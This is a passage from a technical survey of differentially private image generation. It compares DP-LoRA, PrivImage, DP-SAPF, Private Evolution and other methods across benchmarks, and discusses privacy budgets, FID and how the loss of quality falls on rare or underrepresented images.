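LoRA, mentioned earlier as a common way to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, trains even fewer weights. It freezes a weight matrix W of size m × h and adds a correction:

W′ = W + AB

where A has size m × r, B has size r × h, and the rank r is a small number. Only A and B are trained. For a 512 × 512 matrix and r = 16, this means 16,384 numbers instead of 262,144. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained network. The restriction also has a cost, because any useful change to W that doesn't fit this form is out of reach.

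In *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Tsai, Li and colleagues combine LoRA with DP-SGD and noise multiplicity. Their method, DP-LoRA, adds corrections to the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention layer. For 64 × 64 pixel faces, it trains 479,000 of 120 million weights. At the same clipping length and noise multiplier, the privacy noise vector is about one-sixteenth as long as it would be if the whole network were trained.

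On those faces, DP-LoRA had an FID of 8.4 at ε = 10 and 12.0 at ε = 1, compared with 14.3 and 21.1 for DP-LDM. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on DP-LoRA's images was 74.0% accurate at ε = 10 and 67.8% at ε = 1. The same pipeline without privacy reached 79.9%, so privacy lowered accuracy by only about six points at ε = 10.

Liu and colleagues had also tried LoRA, and it did slightly worse than training whole attention matrices. On the 64 × 64 faces at ε = 10, their best LoRA run had an FID of 16.0. The experiments of Tsai and colleagues suggest three reasons for the different outcome:

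- **The extra matrix.** Leaving out the corrections to the output matrix raised their FID from 8.4 to 11.2.
- **Noise multiplicity.** Using one noisy version of each image instead of four raised it to 12.3. Eight versions were no better than four.
- **Longer public pretraining.** At ε = 1, extending the pretraining from 5 to 15 passes over the public data lowered the FID from 21.4 to 16.8, with the private stage unchanged.

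Pretraining complicates any comparison between the methods. With a rank of 8 and only five passes of pretraining, DP-LoRA had an FID of 14.0 at ε = 10, nearly the same as DP-LDM's 14.3. Much of DP-LoRA's lead therefore comes from something other than the low-rank corrections.

The two papers also give different counts of the weights DP-LDM trains. Liu and colleagues report about 10% of the network, or 8 million weights for the 64 × 64 faces. Tsai and colleagues count 72 million for the same task, or about 60%. If the larger count is right, training few weights explains less of DP-LDM's good results than Liu and colleagues believed.

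The size of the public dataset matters even more. When Tsai and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, the FID for 32 × 32 faces at ε = 10 rose from 7.7 to 39.3. That is worse than the 21.1 Dockhorn and colleagues achieved without public images, though they used a different network.

### Choosing the public images

ImageNet contains many pictures that have little to do with a given sensitive dataset. Li, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *PRIVIMAGE*, select the relevant ones before pretraining, without revealing much about the sensitive images:

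1. Train an ordinary classifier on ImageNet to recognize its categories.
2. Run it on every sensitive image and note the k₁ most likely categories.
3. Count how often each category comes up, and add Gaussian noise to the counts.
4. Pretrain only on public images from the k₂ categories with the highest noisy counts.

Adding one sensitive image raises k₁ of the counts by one each, which moves the list of counts by a Euclidean distance of √k₁. The noise is proportional to this distance. This step uses a negligible part of the privacy budget because it is a single query that returns few numbers.

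If the sensitive images have labels, the method selects public images separately for each class and gives them that class's label. In an example from the paper, the classifier matches pictures of horses to the category "zebra", so pretraining would use zebra images labelled "horse".

PrivImage can pretrain on as little as 1% of ImageNet, which allows a smaller network, in this case one with 1.8 million weights. On CIFAR-10 its FID was 27.6 at ε = 10 and 29.8 at ε = 1, so a tenfold stricter ε worsened FID only slightly. A simple convolutional classifier trained on the generated images was 68.8% and 66.2% accurate, respectively.

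Li and colleagues also pretrained a network of the same size on all of ImageNet. At ε = 10 it had an FID of 66.8, and the classifier was 30.4% accurate. Selecting the pretraining data therefore makes a big difference for small networks. But the 80-million-weight model of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, which was pretrained on all of ImageNet, had an FID of 9.8. A developer with enough computing power may gain more from a large network than from careful selection. PrivImage's results also became erratic when the network was too large.

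### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion

The methods so far start by pretraining a new network. Starting from a published model such as Stable Diffusion is more convenient, and such a model was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. But it also has about a billion weights, and training recipes that worked on smaller networks can fail badly on it.

In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) used DP-LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10. The FID was 384, and a classifier trained on the generated images was 13.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Without privacy noise, LoRA gave an FID of 12.9 and 82.4% accuracy, so the noise caused the poor results. Much of the damage came from the middle of the network, where the noise was large compared with the gradients. Excluding the attention layer there alone lowered the FID to 31.3 and raised accuracy to 69.7%.

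DP-SAPF automates this kind of choice, using part of the privacy budget to do so. It computes each sensitive image's gradient for all the query, key and value matrices, clips it, averages over the dataset and adds noise. Matrices with a large average gradient most need to change, and the noise is least likely to obscure their gradients. The method applies LoRA to these matrices and freezes the rest. At the default settings, the selection accounted for 0.17% of the total privacy loss, and results were similar whether it kept 20% or 50% of the matrices.

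Gong and colleagues tested four published models on four datasets. These are the results for Stable Diffusion v1.5, with accuracy measured on real images:

| Dataset | Image size | FID, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| CelebA, by gender | 256 × 256 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 84.2% | 90.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 96 × 96 | 139.0 | 145.0 | 72.5% | 79.9% |
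| Retinal scans, four classes | 128 × 128 | 85.4 | 77.9 | 44.6% | 46.2% |

DP-LoRA reached at most 66.3% accuracy on these datasets with this model. But a much simpler rule, training only the query matrices that connect the picture to the prompt, closed most of the gap. With this rule, DP-LoRA had an FID of 25.4 and an accuracy of 72.0% on CIFAR-10, and an FID of 34.0 and an accuracy of 85.8% on CelebA. The main lesson is probably to train few matrices in a model this large. Choosing them by gradient adds a few more points of accuracy.

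The medical results are weak. An accuracy of 46.2% on retinal scans is better than the 25% expected from guessing, but too low for clinical use. The scans look very different from the natural images Stable Diffusion was trained on. Even a version of Stable Diffusion specialized in medical images reached only 43.4%.

In this comparison, FID was a poor guide to how useful the images were for training a classifier. Private Evolution leaves the public model unchanged and repeatedly generates images, refining those most similar to the sensitive ones. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, its FID was much better than DP-SAPF's (10.9 compared with 26.6), but a classifier trained on its images was less accurate (66.9% compared with 74.6%). The public model produces sharp images, but without fine-tuning it captures less of what distinguishes one class from another.

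### Private outlines, public details

Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling*, limit what the private stage has to learn about each picture. They guess that most sensitive content lies in a picture's coarse structure, such as the shape of a face, and that details such as skin texture or foliage are generic enough for a public model to fill in.

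A wavelet transform separates an image's coarse structure from its fine detail. In its simplest form, it replaces each block of 2 × 2 pixels with one average and three differences. The averages form a half-size copy of the image, and the differences record horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Repeating the step on the smaller copy gives an even coarser one. Reversing the steps restores the original exactly.

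DP-SGD fine-tunes a pretrained model on only the coarse part of each sensitive image. To make a new picture, the fine-tuned model generates a coarse version from a caption, and the original pretrained model adds the detail. Adding the detail causes no further privacy loss because this step doesn't use the sensitive images. The model is autoregressive, meaning it generates a picture piece by piece, rather than a diffusion model. The same two-step approach could work for diffusion models, since many of them already generate a small picture first and then enlarge it.

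If the guess about coarse structure is wrong, picture quality would suffer, but the privacy guarantee would still hold because fine detail from the sensitive images never enters the training. In a pathology slide, for example, fine texture may distinguish a tumour, and a public model would replace it with plausible but meaningless texture.

Bayrooti and colleagues tested the method on MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, and on MM-CelebA-HQ, which pairs celebrity faces with captions. They report that its image quality and match in style are competitive with or better than those of other leading private methods. Their setting treats the captions as public, so a caption that names a person or a diagnosis would need separate protection, for instance by using a private language model to write new captions.

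### Results on faces

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did not test their method on faces, but the later papers used CelebA or datasets derived from it. The table lists the FIDs these papers report for their own methods, along with DPDM, which uses no public data, for comparison. The 256 × 256 results are for images conditioned on gender.

| Image size | Method | FID, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
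| 32 × 32 | DPDM | 71.8 | 21.1 |
| 32 × 32 | PrivImage | 26.0 | 19.1 |
| 32 × 32 | DP-LDM | 25.8 | 16.2 |
| 32 × 32 | DP-LoRA | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| 64 × 64 | DPDM | not reported | 78.3 |
| 64 × 64 | PrivImage | 71.4 | 49.3 |
| 64 × 64 | DP-LDM | 21.1 | 14.3 |
| 64 × 64 | DP-LoRA | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| 256 × 256 | DP-LDM | 25.6 | 19.0 |
| 256 × 256 | DP-LoRA | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| 256 × 256 | DP-SAPF | 25.0 | 23.6 |

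The papers use different networks and numbers of generated pictures, both of which affect FID, so small differences in the table mean little. At 32 × 32 pixels and ε = 10, public data improves most methods only modestly, and DP-FETA reached an FID of 16.1 without any. Pretraining matters far more at ε = 1 or at higher resolution, where training from scratch yields distorted faces.

Two experiments generated faces from text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on 400 million captioned web images and got an FID of 15.6 at 256 × 256 pixels and ε = 10. They remark that the samples follow the prompts without being identical to training images, but this is an impression from examples, not the result of an extraction attack. Tsai and colleagues generated 512 × 512 pixel images with textual inversion, which leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and learns only the encoding of a new word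 that stands for the sensitive images. The FID was 48.9 at ε = 10 and 41.1 without privacy, so most of the shortfall comes from textual inversion itself.

Tsai and colleagues also found that DP-LoRA generated better images of women than of men at every privacy budget. They attribute this to the larger number of women in the dataset. All these budgets apply per image, and CelebA has about 20 images per person on average.

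### PAC privacy, a different guarantee

Fine-tuning can also aim for a guarantee other than differential privacy. Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy, which limits the mutual information between the sensitive data and the released model, a measure of how much the model reveals about the data on average. To apply it, a developer could fine-tune a model many times on random subsets of the images, measure how much the resulting weights vary, and add noise in proportion. This requires no gradient clipping and often less noise, because the noise depends on the measured variation rather than the worst case.

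Let κ be an attacker's chance of success before seeing the model and p the chance afterwards. If the mutual information is at most I, then

p · ln(p/κ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − κ)) ≤ I

For I = 0.1, the chance of guessing membership correctly can rise from 50% to at most 72%, and the chance of a near-copy of an image can rise from 10⁻¹² to as much as 0.5%. Under Gaussian differential privacy, a budget with the same 72% cap on membership guessing would limit the chance of a near-copy to about two in a billion.

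For unguessable images, this bound is therefore much weaker. It is an average, so a procedure that usually reveals nothing but in rare cases reveals everything can satisfy it. It also holds only if the training images were drawn at random in the way the developer assumed. Differential privacy makes no such assumption, and its bound covers every image, including the most unusual.

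## Benchmark comparisons of image quality at different privacy budgets

Published results for private image generators are hard to compare because each paper uses its own network, public data and classifier. In *DPImageBench*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) reran twelve methods under one protocol and corrected a common error in how researchers measure accuracy.

### Twelve methods under one protocol

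The benchmark treats seven datasets as sensitive: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA, Camelyon17, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and EuroSAT (satellite pictures of ten types of land). ImageNet is the default public dataset. The researchers shrink larger pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, except in a separate test on faces. Every diffusion network has 3.8 million weights, not counting the extra network that compresses images for latent models. For each dataset, the researchers generate 60,000 pictures with each method, train a classifier on them and test it on real pictures.

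The privacy unit is one image, and δ is 1/(N · ln N) for N training images, or about 2 · 10⁻⁶ for CIFAR-10. Three of the methods originally defined neighbouring datasets by swapping an image instead of adding or removing one. Their budgets are still comparable with the others here, although this difference often prevents comparison. These methods release an average of m feature vectors of length at most 1, and swapping an image moves that average by at most 2/m. Adding or removing an image has the same limit, because it also changes the number by which the sum is divided.

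Six of the twelve methods train diffusion models with DP-SGD. Of these, DPDM and DP-FETA use no public images, while PDP-Diffusion (the benchmark's name for the approach of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues), DP-LDM, DP-LoRA and PrivImage pretrain on ImageNet. Five methods train GANs. DP-GAN applies DP-SGD to the discriminator, and GS-WGAN adds noise to the gradients passed from the discriminator to the generator. DP-MERF and DP-NTK add noise to a summary of the dataset, and DP-Kernel adds it to the training loss. The twelfth method, Private Evolution, requires no training. Gong and colleagues excluded DP-Promise, another recent method, because they believe its privacy proof is wrong.

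### Choosing a classifier on the test set

A classifier's accuracy on real images goes up and down as it trains on generated ones, so researchers have to choose which version to keep. The papers that introduced Private Evolution, GS-WGAN, DP-LoRA, DP-FETA and PrivImage kept the version that did best on the sensitive test set and reported its accuracy on that same set. Choosing this way inflates the reported accuracy, since the best of many versions is partly lucky, and it also uses sensitive images without privacy protection.

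Gong and colleagues tried two replacements. One uses generated images as the validation set, which uses no additional privacy budget. The other sets aside some real images, counts how many of them each version labels correctly, adds random noise to each count, and keeps the version with the highest noisy count. Because these images are separate from the training images, the privacy budgets for training and selection are not added together. If each uses ε = 1, the total is still ε = 1.

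At ε = 1, accuracy falls by an average of 4.48 percentage points with generated validation images and by 1.33 points with noisy counts. At ε = 10, the falls are 3.00 and 1.12 points. The noise can't explain much of the 1.33-point fall, because its standard deviation at ε = 1 is about 1.4 images and the CIFAR-10 validation set has 5,000. Most of that fall therefore comes from inflation in the old figures.

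Validating on generated pictures instead understates accuracy, because the version that best fits flawed pictures may not be the best on real ones. On EuroSAT at ε = 1, validating this way lowered DP-Kernel's accuracy from 48.2% to 27.0%.

With noisy counts, the same method scored 50.2%, higher than the supposed maximum of 48.2%. A selection rule can't pick a version better than the best one from the same training run, so the two figures must come from different runs. A two-point difference between methods may therefore be due to chance.

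### Accuracy and FID at ε = 1 and ε = 10

The first table gives downstream accuracy in per cent, with classifiers chosen by noisy counts. Each cell shows the accuracy at ε = 1, then at ε = 10. The last row is for a classifier trained on the real images.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | EuroSAT | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | 80.3 / 81.3 | 62.2 / 62.2 | 27.2 / 29.0 | 3.4 / 4.2 | 34.9 / 28.0 | 81.0 / 81.2 | 60.4 / 58.3 |
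| DP-NTK | 50.0 / 91.3 | 64.4 / 76.3 | 17.0 / 28.2 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 22.8 / 30.8 | 61.2 / 64.2 | 53.1 / 64.1 |
| DP-Kernel | 94.0 / 93.6 | 68.4 / 70.0 | 26.4 / 25.1 | 6.0 / 6.1 | 50.2 / 50.2 | 83.0 / 83.7 | 68.0 / 68.7 |
| GS-WGAN | 72.4 / 75.3 | 52.7 / 56.7 | 20.4 / 21.3 | 1.3 / 1.6 | 28.6 / 29.7 | 61.4 / 61.5 | 52.1 / 58.9 |
| DP-GAN | 92.4 / 92.7 | 71.8 / 70.3 | 26.2 / 30.5 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 39.4 / 38.2 | 77.9 / 89.2 | 83.2 / 79.6 |
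| DPDM | 89.2 / 97.7 | 76.4 / 85.6 | 28.9 / 36.8 | 2.4 / 6.4 | 48.8 / 72.8 | 74.5 / 91.8 | 80.6 / 79.5 |
| DP-FETA | 95.6 / 98.1 | 81.7 / 87.3 | 35.1 / 43.3 | 5.0 / 8.1 | 58.0 / 75.0 | 82.3 / 94.2 | 77.3 / 82.9 |
| PDP-Diffusion | 94.5 / 97.4 | 79.2 / 85.4 | 59.3 / 70.1 | 3.9 / 17.3 | 46.6 / 73.8 | 89.4 / 94.0 | 85.2 / 84.8 |
| DP-LDM | 44.2 / 95.5 | 62.3 / 86.3 | 41.7 / 64.8 | 3.5 / 16.9 | 65.1 / 78.8 | 85.8 / 92.4 | 81.9 / 84.7 |
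| DP-LoRA | 82.2 / 97.1 | 63.5 / 83.8 | 64.6 / 77.2 | 4.3 / 33.2 | 70.7 / 83.6 | 87.0 / 92.0 | 84.1 / 87.0 |
| PrivImage | 94.0 / 97.8 | 79.9 / 87.1 | 74.5 / 78.4 | 9.9 / 15.8 | 47.3 / 71.0 | 90.8 / 92.0 | 82.8 / 82.9 |
| Private Evolution | 27.9 / 32.7 | 47.9 / 57.8 | 64.6 / 75.3 | 15.4 / 24.9 | 32.1 / 36.8 | 70.5 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 64.9 |
| Real images | 99.7 | 94.5 | above 93 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 87.7 |

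No method wins everywhere. DP-FETA does best on digits and clothing, PrivImage on CIFAR-10, and DP-LoRA on satellite pictures.

The benchmark's tables give FID only at ε = 10. Li and colleagues report FID at both budgets for methods that use no public data, including their newer method, FETA-Pro. The second table combines results from the two sources.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
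|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM, ε = 1 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 206.4 | 153.9 | 111.9 |
| DPDM, ε = 10 | 4.4 | 17.1 | 110.1 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| DP-FETA, ε = 1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 139.8 | 60.2 | 52.8 |
| DP-FETA, ε = 10 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 95.3 | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| FETA-Pro, ε = 1 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 120.4 | 48.0 | 31.0 |
| FETA-Pro, ε = 10 | 2.5 | 11.6 | 69.0 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| PDP-Diffusion, ε = 10 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 18.4 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
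| DP-LDM, ε = 10 | 99.1 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| DP-LoRA, ε = 10 | 95.4 | 43.7 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 36.8 |
| PrivImage, ε = 10 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Private Evolution, ε = 10 | 45.3 | 23.1 | 9.2 | 22.0 | 69.1 |

The benchmark's shared protocol mostly uses default settings, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage. Dockhorn and colleagues had reported an FID of 71.8 for DPDM on CelebA at ε = 1, less than half the 153.9 in this table.

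### The gap to non-private results

The gap between the best private method and real images depends heavily on the dataset. On Camelyon17, it is 2.5 percentage points at ε = 1 and 0.7 at ε = 10. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize gender, it is 6.9 and 3.5 points. It is 26.8 and 13.9 points on EuroSAT, and 59.2 and 41.4 on CIFAR-100.

Privacy causes only part of this gap, because a classifier also loses accuracy when it trains on images from a non-private generator. Two of the earlier fine-tuning experiments on CIFAR-10 separate these effects by including a run without privacy. With Stable Diffusion v1.5, Gong and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 82.4% without privacy to 74.6% with DP-SAPF at ε = 10 and 73.1% at ε = 1, while FID rose from 12.9 to 26.6 and 32.1. For DP-LoRA, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.0% and 67.8%.

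Differentially private training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six to eight points at ε = 10 and by nine to twelve at ε = 1. At ε = 10, at least half of the total loss relative to real images would occur even with a non-private generator.

### When public pretraining helps

Gong and colleagues conclude that pretraining on public images doesn't always help and that its value depends on how closely those images resemble the sensitive ones. This is easy to check by comparing PDP-Diffusion with DPDM, because the two methods are identical except that PDP-Diffusion adds pretraining.

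At ε = 10, pretraining on ImageNet raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.8% to 70.1%. Accuracy changes by no more than one point on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EuroSAT, whose images look nothing like ImageNet photographs, but rises by 5.3 points on Camelyon17. The earlier comparison of DP-LDM with DP-FETA left it unclear whether pretraining on photographs helps with tissue patches, and this cleaner comparison shows that it does. FID improves on every dataset, falling from 168.8 to 24.2 on EuroSAT and from 29.2 to 6.1 on Camelyon17. The gain in classifier accuracy depends on how similar the images are to the pretraining photographs, but the generated images become more realistic even without much similarity.

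Changing the public dataset gives more direct evidence. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.3% with ImageNet, which contains mostly images of objects, and 42.3% with Places365, a collection of scenes. On Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 77.2% with ImageNet and 76.1% with Places365.

The researchers also pretrained PDP-Diffusion on different parts of ImageNet before fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10:

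| Public images used | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% that match the sensitive images, chosen as in PrivImage | 78.9% |
| The matching 5% plus a random 5% | 73.7% |
| All of ImageNet | 70.1% |
| A random 10% | 59.5% |
| A random 5% | 53.8% |

Adding unrelated images to the matching ones lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. Gong and colleagues suggest that the model learns useless links between labels and images from the unrelated ones. In this default setup, public images have random labels unless the method selects matching images. PrivImage, which gives matching public images meaningful labels, lost 34.4 points when pretrained without labels.

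Earlier experiments on PrivImage suggested that small networks might perform better under private training. In the benchmark, network size had a small and irregular effect. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.2% with 11.1 million weights, 76.0% with 19.6 million and 79.5% with 44.2 million. When the batch size was increased from 4,096 to 16,384 images, accuracy no longer dipped at the middle size.

### Faces at higher resolutions

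Gong and colleagues also generated CelebA faces at three resolutions, all at ε = 10. For each image width in pixels, the table gives downstream accuracy, then FID.

| Method | Accuracy, 32 | Accuracy, 64 | Accuracy, 128 | FID, 32 | FID, 64 | FID, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-LDM | 92.4% | 90.2% | 83.6% | 40.4 | 110.7 | 156.1 |
| DP-LoRA | 92.0% | 82.6% | 78.0% | 32.2 | 99.2 | 169.9 |
| PDP-Diffusion | 94.0% | 92.7% | 74.1% | 8.1 | 91.7 | 121.1 |
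| DPDM | 91.8% | 78.7% | 71.1% | 28.8 | 106.7 | 210.8 |
| DP-FETA | 94.2% | 82.6% | 69.3% | 24.8 | 89.4 | 173.6 |
| Private Evolution | 74.2% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 22.0 | 26.8 | 59.4 |
| PrivImage | 92.0% | 91.3% | 61.2% | 11.3 | 23.6 | 106.3 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 61% of the time, so PrivImage's faces at 128 × 128 pixels are useless for this task. The researchers conclude that private methods still perform poorly at high resolutions.

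That conclusion applies mainly to small networks. Using a network of 120 million weights, Tsai and colleagues reported an FID of 8.4 for DP-LoRA on 64 × 64 faces, compared with 99.2 here. Gong and colleagues later used DP-SAPF to fine-tune Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion specialized for lifelike images, on 256 × 256 faces. Accuracy was 92.1% and FID was 19.2 at ε = 10, compared with 88.5% and 23.5 at ε = 1. A large pretrained model can already generate sharp faces, so private training has to change it less.

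### Why simple summaries do well at ε = 0.2

Lowering ε from 10 to 1 worsens DPDM's results on most datasets but hardly affects those of DP-MERF and DP-Kernel. On Fashion-MNIST, Gong and colleagues tested ε as low as 0.2, where DP-Kernel and DP-MERF had the highest accuracies of all methods, at 71.2% and 70.6%.

DP-MERF turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and adds noise to the average embedding. It uses random Fourier features, for which Li and colleagues give the formula. Write the image's pixels as a vector h and draw K/2 random vectors ω_j of the same length. Each ω_j contributes two numbers:

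√(2/K) · cos(ω_j · h) and √(2/K) · sin(ω_j · h)

Since cos² + sin² = 1, the squares of an embedding's K numbers add up to 1, so every embedding has length 1. This limits each image's influence without clipping. The average embedding describes the dataset, and two datasets with nearly equal averages contain similar images. DP-MERF adds Gaussian noise to this average once, then trains a generator until the average embedding of its images nearly matches the noisy one. The training consumes no more of the privacy budget because it never uses the real images.

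DP-MERF's advantage at small ε comes from having few numbers to protect. In the benchmark, K is 10,000, and DP-MERF keeps a separate total for each of the ten classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a class total divided by the size of the whole dataset has a length of at most about 0.1, and the Gaussian formula gives noise of length about 0.067 at ε = 0.2. In DPDM's original run at that ε, the noise was 27 times as long as the longest possible sum of gradients. Part of this noise cancels over DPDM's thousands of steps, but the sum of its gradients never reaches that maximum length.

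A larger privacy budget reduces the noise, but it can't restore what the summary leaves out. When ε increases from 1 to 10, DP-Kernel's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rises from 68.4% to 70.0%, while DPDM's rises from 76.4% to 85.6%.

The result at ε = 0.2 is also fairly fragile. It comes from one dataset, on which DP-MERF scored only 62.2% at ε = 1, even though a looser budget should not lower the score. Dockhorn and colleagues had reported 72.3% for DPDM at ε = 0.2, higher than either winner's score, but they used a looser δ and settings tuned for accuracy.

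FETA-Pro combines both approaches. It first trains a diffusion model on blurry average images, as DP-FETA does. Next, it trains a small generator to match the noisy Fourier averages and trains the diffusion model further on that generator's images. Finally, it trains the diffusion model on the real images with DP-SGD. On CelebA at ε = 1, its accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 82.3% for DP-FETA and 74.5% for DPDM. The Fourier averages help most where pixel averages show little. On Camelyon17, FID at ε = 1 was 52.8 with pixel averages, 45.2 with Fourier averages and 31.0 with both.

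### Private Evolution

Private Evolution avoids training altogether. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, use an existing image generator and need only two operations from it: making random pictures and making variations of a given picture. The method works as follows:

1. Generate a set of random pictures.
2. For each sensitive image, find the generated picture with the closest embedding and give that picture one vote.
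3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every picture's vote count, and set counts below a threshold H to zero.
4. Draw pictures at random in proportion to the noisy counts.
5. Replace them with variations, and repeat from step 2.

Adding or removing a sensitive image changes one count by 1, so each round is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/σ. Over T rounds, μ = √T/σ. If the images have labels, the method treats each class separately. The budget stays the same because each image belongs to only one class.

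The threshold matters because most vote counts are small. With eight rounds, as in DPImageBench, a budget of (ε, δ) = (0.67, 10⁻⁵) requires noise with a standard deviation of about 15 votes. Without a threshold, pictures that received no votes would often be kept because of noise alone.

At that budget, Lin and colleagues obtained an FID of 7.87 on CIFAR-10 with a generator trained on ImageNet. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, who fine-tuned their generator, had needed ε = 32 to get below 7.9. A classifier trained on 50,000 of Lin and colleagues' generated images was about 79% accurate, six percentage points higher than one trained on images from the fine-tuned generator.

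Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the sensitive images never enter the generator, so users don't have to trust the company that runs it. The company sees the pictures chosen for variation, but the privacy budget already covers them. Users can also request unlimited variations of the final pictures.

The method can only find pictures that the public generator is reasonably likely to make. Its accuracy in the benchmark was 32.7% on MNIST and 36.8% on EuroSAT, even at ε = 10. In the original paper, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 80.3% at ε = 10, compared with 91.1% for fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning result had the advantage of a pretrained classifier. A larger privacy budget doesn't help much. When Gong and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 256 × 256 faces, accuracy fell from 68.0% at ε = 1 to 64.1% at ε = 10.

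One way around this limit is to replace the generator with computer graphics programs or physics simulators, as Lin, Baltrusaitis and Wang (2025) do in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3*. These can suit data for which no good image model exists.

Lin, Gopi and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion on two sets of 100 photographs, each showing one of their cats. The generated pictures captured the key features of each cat, so the method can work with very little data. However, a per-image budget gives little protection to a cat that appears in all 100 photographs.

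### Private retrieval

A retrieval-augmented diffusion model looks up images related to a prompt and uses their embeddings to guide generation. *DP-RDM* (2024) keeps the sensitive images in a retrieval database instead of training on them, and adds noise to the retrieved embeddings to make the lookup private. For the prompt "abstract light background", the model produced a coherent picture, although its training data, ImageNet, is unlikely to contain similar images. The paper selected its examples by an automatic score for how well each picture matches its prompt, so typical results are probably worse.

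The model has to learn to handle noisy embeddings during its public training. Without this preparation, it did worse than a version that used only public images.

Retrieval also uses the sensitive images again for every prompt, so its privacy budget has to cover a fixed number of prompts. The published examples use ε = 10 for 100 prompts. A model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 10 can generate any number of pictures without further privacy loss.

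### Who bears the loss

Unusual images lose the most quality. The privacy guarantee means that removing any one image from the training data hardly changes the model, so the model can't learn much that only that image shows.

DP-SGD lowers image quality in two ways. Clipping shortens long gradients, which often come from images that the model fits badly. The added noise then obscures features that only a few images share. In the MNIST run of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, each image took part in about 273 of 4,000 steps and could contribute at most 273C in total, where C is the clipping length. The total noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of about 2.85C · √4,000, or 180C. Suppose a tenth of each image's gradient helps the model learn a certain feature. If only one image has that feature, it contributes at most 27C, far less than the noise, whereas 100 such images could contribute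 up to 2,700C.

Vitaly Feldman explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) why such losses can matter for overall accuracy. Many natural datasets have a long tail of small groups that have only a few examples each but together make up a large share of the data. A classifier may have to memorize the label of a single training example to recognize others from the same group. Differential privacy limits this memorization, so accuracy falls on the tail. Feldman's argument concerns classifiers, but a generator also needs to learn from rare examples to produce similar images.

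*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reports that training classifiers with DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups. For example, a gender classifier lost more accuracy on faces with darker skin than on faces with lighter skin.

The evidence for generators is less direct. Gong and colleagues measure recall, the share of real images with a generated image close to them, and precision, the share of generated images close to a real one. On CelebA at ε = 10, DPDM had a precision of 0.60 but a recall of only 0.15. Most of its faces were plausible, but they covered only a small part of the dataset's variety. Recall rose to 0.61 with public pretraining, but the benchmark does not report which people are missing.

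At ε = 10, the best private accuracy is about 15 points below that of real images on CIFAR-10 and 41 points below on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 45,000 training images in the benchmark, but CIFAR-100 has only 450 per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. The smaller classes probably explain part of the larger gap, though CIFAR-100 also requires finer distinctions.

Private Evolution has the same weakness. With σ ≈ 15, a sensitive image that resembles no other adds one vote to a count that noise typically shifts by about 15.

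### What FID fails to show

Images with a poor FID can still be useful. On MNIST at ε = 10, DP-LoRA had an FID of 95.4, yet a classifier trained on its digits was 97.1% accurate. Much of the problem was image size, as FID fell to 12.1 when Gong and colleagues enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels. Conversely, Private Evolution had the best FID of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10, at 9.2, but classifiers trained on its images were less accurate than those trained on images from DP-LoRA and PrivImage.

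FID also combines realism and variety in one number, so a poor score doesn't show which is lacking. On CIFAR-10, DP-GAN had an FID of 138.7. Its precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.01 indicate that its images resembled real ones but had little variety.

FID also does not reliably detect copying, so the benchmark includes Feature Likelihood Divergence, which gets worse when generated images are too close to training images. However, for several methods, generated tissue patches scored better than real ones on this measure, even though the generated patches were less useful for training a classifier.

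FID can hide the loss of a small group. If a group makes up a share p of the dataset and its average features lie at a distance d from everyone else's, leaving it out shifts the overall average by p · d. FID squares this shift, so for a group of 1% with d = 10, the difference in averages adds only 0.01 to FID, and the covariance term adds somewhat more. A generator could stop producing such a group, and its FID might change by less than the difference between two training runs.

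## Attacks and audits on trained models

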